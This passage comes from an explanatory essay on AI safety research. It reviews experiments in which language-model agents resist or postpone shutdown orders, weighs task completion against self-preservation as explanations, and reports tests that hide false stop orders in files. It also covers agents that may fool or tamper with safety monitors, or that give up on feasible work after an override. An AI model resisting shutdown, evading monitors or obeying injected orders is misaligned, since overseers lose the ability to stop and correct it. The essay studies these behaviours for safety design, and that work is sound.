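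A model might also obey because it recognizes a test. The researchers had two other language models estimate how likely each conversation was to be an evaluation. The average estimates were 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, slightly below the 0.81 the judges gave a separate set of conversations from real use. Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never resisted on SWE-chat, so their obedience on the other two collections persisted in a more realistic setting. However, the judges' estimates may not reflect how likely the tested models thought an evaluation was.

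### Genuine and false orders

An agent that obeys anything resembling a stop order is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues therefore ran further tests without signatures. In some, the order arrived the normal way, as a message to the agent. In others, they hid it in a file or database result that the agent read during its task, where a well-designed agent should ignore it.

The runs with and without the signature check scored resistance differently, so their published rates are not directly comparable. Without the check, any response other than stopping counted as resistance, while with it, responses that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or malformed ones, went into a separate category. On Terminal-Bench, removing the check raised the published resistance rate from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23.0% for Fable 5, but some of that increase may come from the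 change in scoring. The share of responses in which the model stopped gives a fairer comparison.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Stopped, with a check available | Stopped, without a check | Obeyed a hidden false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
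| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check a signature, and DeepSeek stopped less often. The signature may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-5.6-Sol asked for a check in only about 7% of these tests and still stopped almost every time. The instructions that came with the signatures also told the models that a trusted operator might order them to stop, and this may have helped whether or not they checked.

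The models that stopped most readily without a check were often the easiest to fool. Gemini obeyed 26 of the 32 hidden orders, while Qwen, the most resistant model, obeyed none. Biyani and colleagues conclude that when agents can't check an order's source, making them less likely to ignore real orders makes them more likely to obey fake ones, and vice versa.

The trade-off is not strict, though. All the hidden orders used the same wording, a human overseer's request for an emergency halt. When that request arrived as a normal message, Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed every time, but each obeyed only 5 of the 32 hidden orders. The source of the order apparently affected how these two models responded, even without a signature. A factory could help by sending genuine stop orders through a channel that nothing else can write to.

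### Why the agents carry on

Biyani and colleagues used another AI system to classify the reasons the resisting models gave in the runs with signatures.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Accepts the order, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
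| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

In the remaining responses, the agents gave other reasons. A stated reason may not be the real one, and about half of the responses on SWE-bench included no reason at all. Some of the apparent resistance was probably accidental. On SWE-chat, in 46% of the resisting responses to a plain order to stop, the agent accepted the order but selected the command for postponing it.

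Experiments best support the explanation that agents resist shutdown because they want to finish the task. Google DeepMind's models all accepted a shutdown that came after they had submitted their answers. In *ShutdownMod*, when a check was available, agents on all three collections resisted least if the order told them the task was cancelled, which left them nothing to finish. Kimi confirmed the signature on one order but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its completed fix. When told in another order that it had used most of its budget, Kimi took this as a reason to hurry.

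Unclear instructions also contribute, as the effect of Google DeepMind's wording shows. But that experiment can't distinguish a model that misunderstands what people want from one that understands but prefers to finish its task until an instruction is strong enough to outweigh that preference. Misunderstanding alone doesn't easily explain Codex-mini's 47%, because its instructions were to allow the shutdown even if the task was incomplete.

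A commenter on the 2025 experiments suspected that the models were behaving as though an automatic grader were still scoring them, as in training, and tested this by rewriting the instructions as scoring rules. The model would earn points for the maths problems unless it was notified of a shutdown, after which it could earn points only by allowing it. Under these rules, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini did so once in 100.

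The o3 result is the most convincing because the commenter had tuned the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini. It fits the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3. If that explains it, an agent in a plant may respond more to what it treats as success than to a separate safety rule. Engineers would do well to describe accepting an override as part of the job rather than an exception to it.

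Doubt about who sent the order explains some resistance but not all of it. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen resisted in 28.7% of the tests where it received no confirmation of the signature and in 1.8% of those where it did. The models chose whether to check, so the confirmation may not have caused the whole difference. Qwen also resisted much less when the order came late in a recording, largely because it called the order suspicious less often. On SWE-chat, by contrast, about 61% of all resisting responses came after the model had received confirmation that the order was genuine.

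Evidence for self-preservation is weaker. In the 2025 experiments, every model tested resisted substantially more when a warning said that the computer held the only copy of the model and that it would never run again. A drive to survive would explain this, but the models might also have recognized an unrealistic story and played their part in it. When Google DeepMind combined clear instructions with a warning that the model would be wiped, every model still accepted the shutdown. With the commenter's scoring rules and a warning much like the original one, models resisted in between 0 and 2 runs in 100. If these models had any wish to survive, it was too weak to override a clear statement of what they were supposed to do.

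That is somewhat reassuring about the models, but the best-supported explanation is also the one the factory argument relies on. A primary agent whose job is to produce as many units as possible always has unfinished work.

### When an automatic monitor overrules the agent

No published experiment appears to have given a capable agent a production goal, an automatic monitor that overrules its unsafe actions, and a way to tamper with that monitor. But some existing systems have some of these features, and their behavior is informative.

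*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a design very close to the factory's. A language model proposes how to handle a fault in an industrial process, a simulation tests the proposal, and a validator accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If none is accepted, a safety override gives control to a cautious fallback policy or a human operator. The repeated attempts would help an honest agent find a safe action, but they would also give an agent more chances to get an unsafe one past the validator.

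A similar arrangement is already in everyday use for software. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a restricted environment and needs approval for actions that reach beyond it. With a feature called Auto-review, a separate AI agent decides whether to approve them. According to OpenAI, this reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it considers. It blocks the rest but leaves Codex running, so a rejection is more like an override than a shutdown.

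The agent then receives the reviewer's reasons. According to OpenAI's documentation, it is also told not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and either to continue with a substantially safer alternative or to ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent goes on to find an acceptable solution in more than half of cases, which looks like compliance.

Some of this apparent compliance may come from actions that merely fooled the reviewer, which would count as "acceptable" solutions if the term means whatever the reviewer approves. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and makes them less likely by ending the run after repeated rejections. Three in a row are enough in the version the documentation describes. Ending the run limits the number of attempts, but it also gives an agent trying to finish its task a stronger incentive to get its next action past the reviewer by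 any means.

Another coding experiment found that agents gave up too easily. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 automatic safety rules, learned from earlier failures, to a coding agent and compared its behaviour with and without them. Human reviewers found 129 cases in which the rules prevented an abnormal action, and in 100 of these the agent still completed all the harmless work. They also found 32 cases in which the rules had only a bad effect, including seven with an abnormal action that had not occurred without the rules. The agent left some harmless work undone in 55 runs overall, and the paper names giving up on feasible work as the main remaining problem.

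In a factory, the equivalent would be an agent that stops baking a product after one override, when a slightly cooler oven would have been enough. That would inconvenience the owner without endangering the workers. The argument from expected value predicts the opposite behavior, because an agent that wanted as much output as possible would look for another way to get it.

Results like these could still hide attempts to get around a monitor. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations count the harm that occurs and rarely measure the violations that agents attempt. If a monitor blocks every dangerous action, the safety record will be perfect whether the agent accepts the monitor's decisions or keeps looking for ways around them.

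Enforcement can stop an agent whether or not it cooperates. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent older models an order to stop during a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials, and ran an average of about 2.5 more commands. They always mentioned the order when it appeared as a message in the conversation, but never when it appeared in a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials. Munirathinam then added a program outside the model that ended the run as soon as the order appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the same task relied on the models' cooperation. The models had no access to this program, so the result confirms the value of keeping the stop mechanism outside the model but doesn't test whether a model would attack it.

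The stop-order tests also don't let the model comply and keep working. A model partway through a list of maths problems could only accept the shutdown or interfere with it, whereas the factory agent can lower the heat and continue. This should make resistance less common than in the maths test, and the behaviour of the coding agents that found safer alternatives is consistent with this.

In other respects, the tests may make agents look safer than they would be in a plant. *ShutdownMod* begins when the order to stop arrives. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving it would therefore get a perfect score. So would an agent that used the fan. The tests cover only goals that the models received in their instructions, whereas a plant's agent might have learned, over months of training, to value output. They also mostly observe one decision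 at a time, while an agent that the submodule overrules every day would have many chances to notice what the overrides depend on.

A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could put a current model in charge of a simulated oven, with a production target, a submodule that reads a thermometer, and a fan that the model needs for ordinary cooling. The fan would also affect the thermometer in only half of the runs. If the model pointed the fan at the thermometer more often in those runs, and ran the oven hotter as a result, it would be tampering. Researchers could then vary how often false alarms occur and how much the oven can produce when run safely, to see whether the model responds to the same quantities as the calculated agent.
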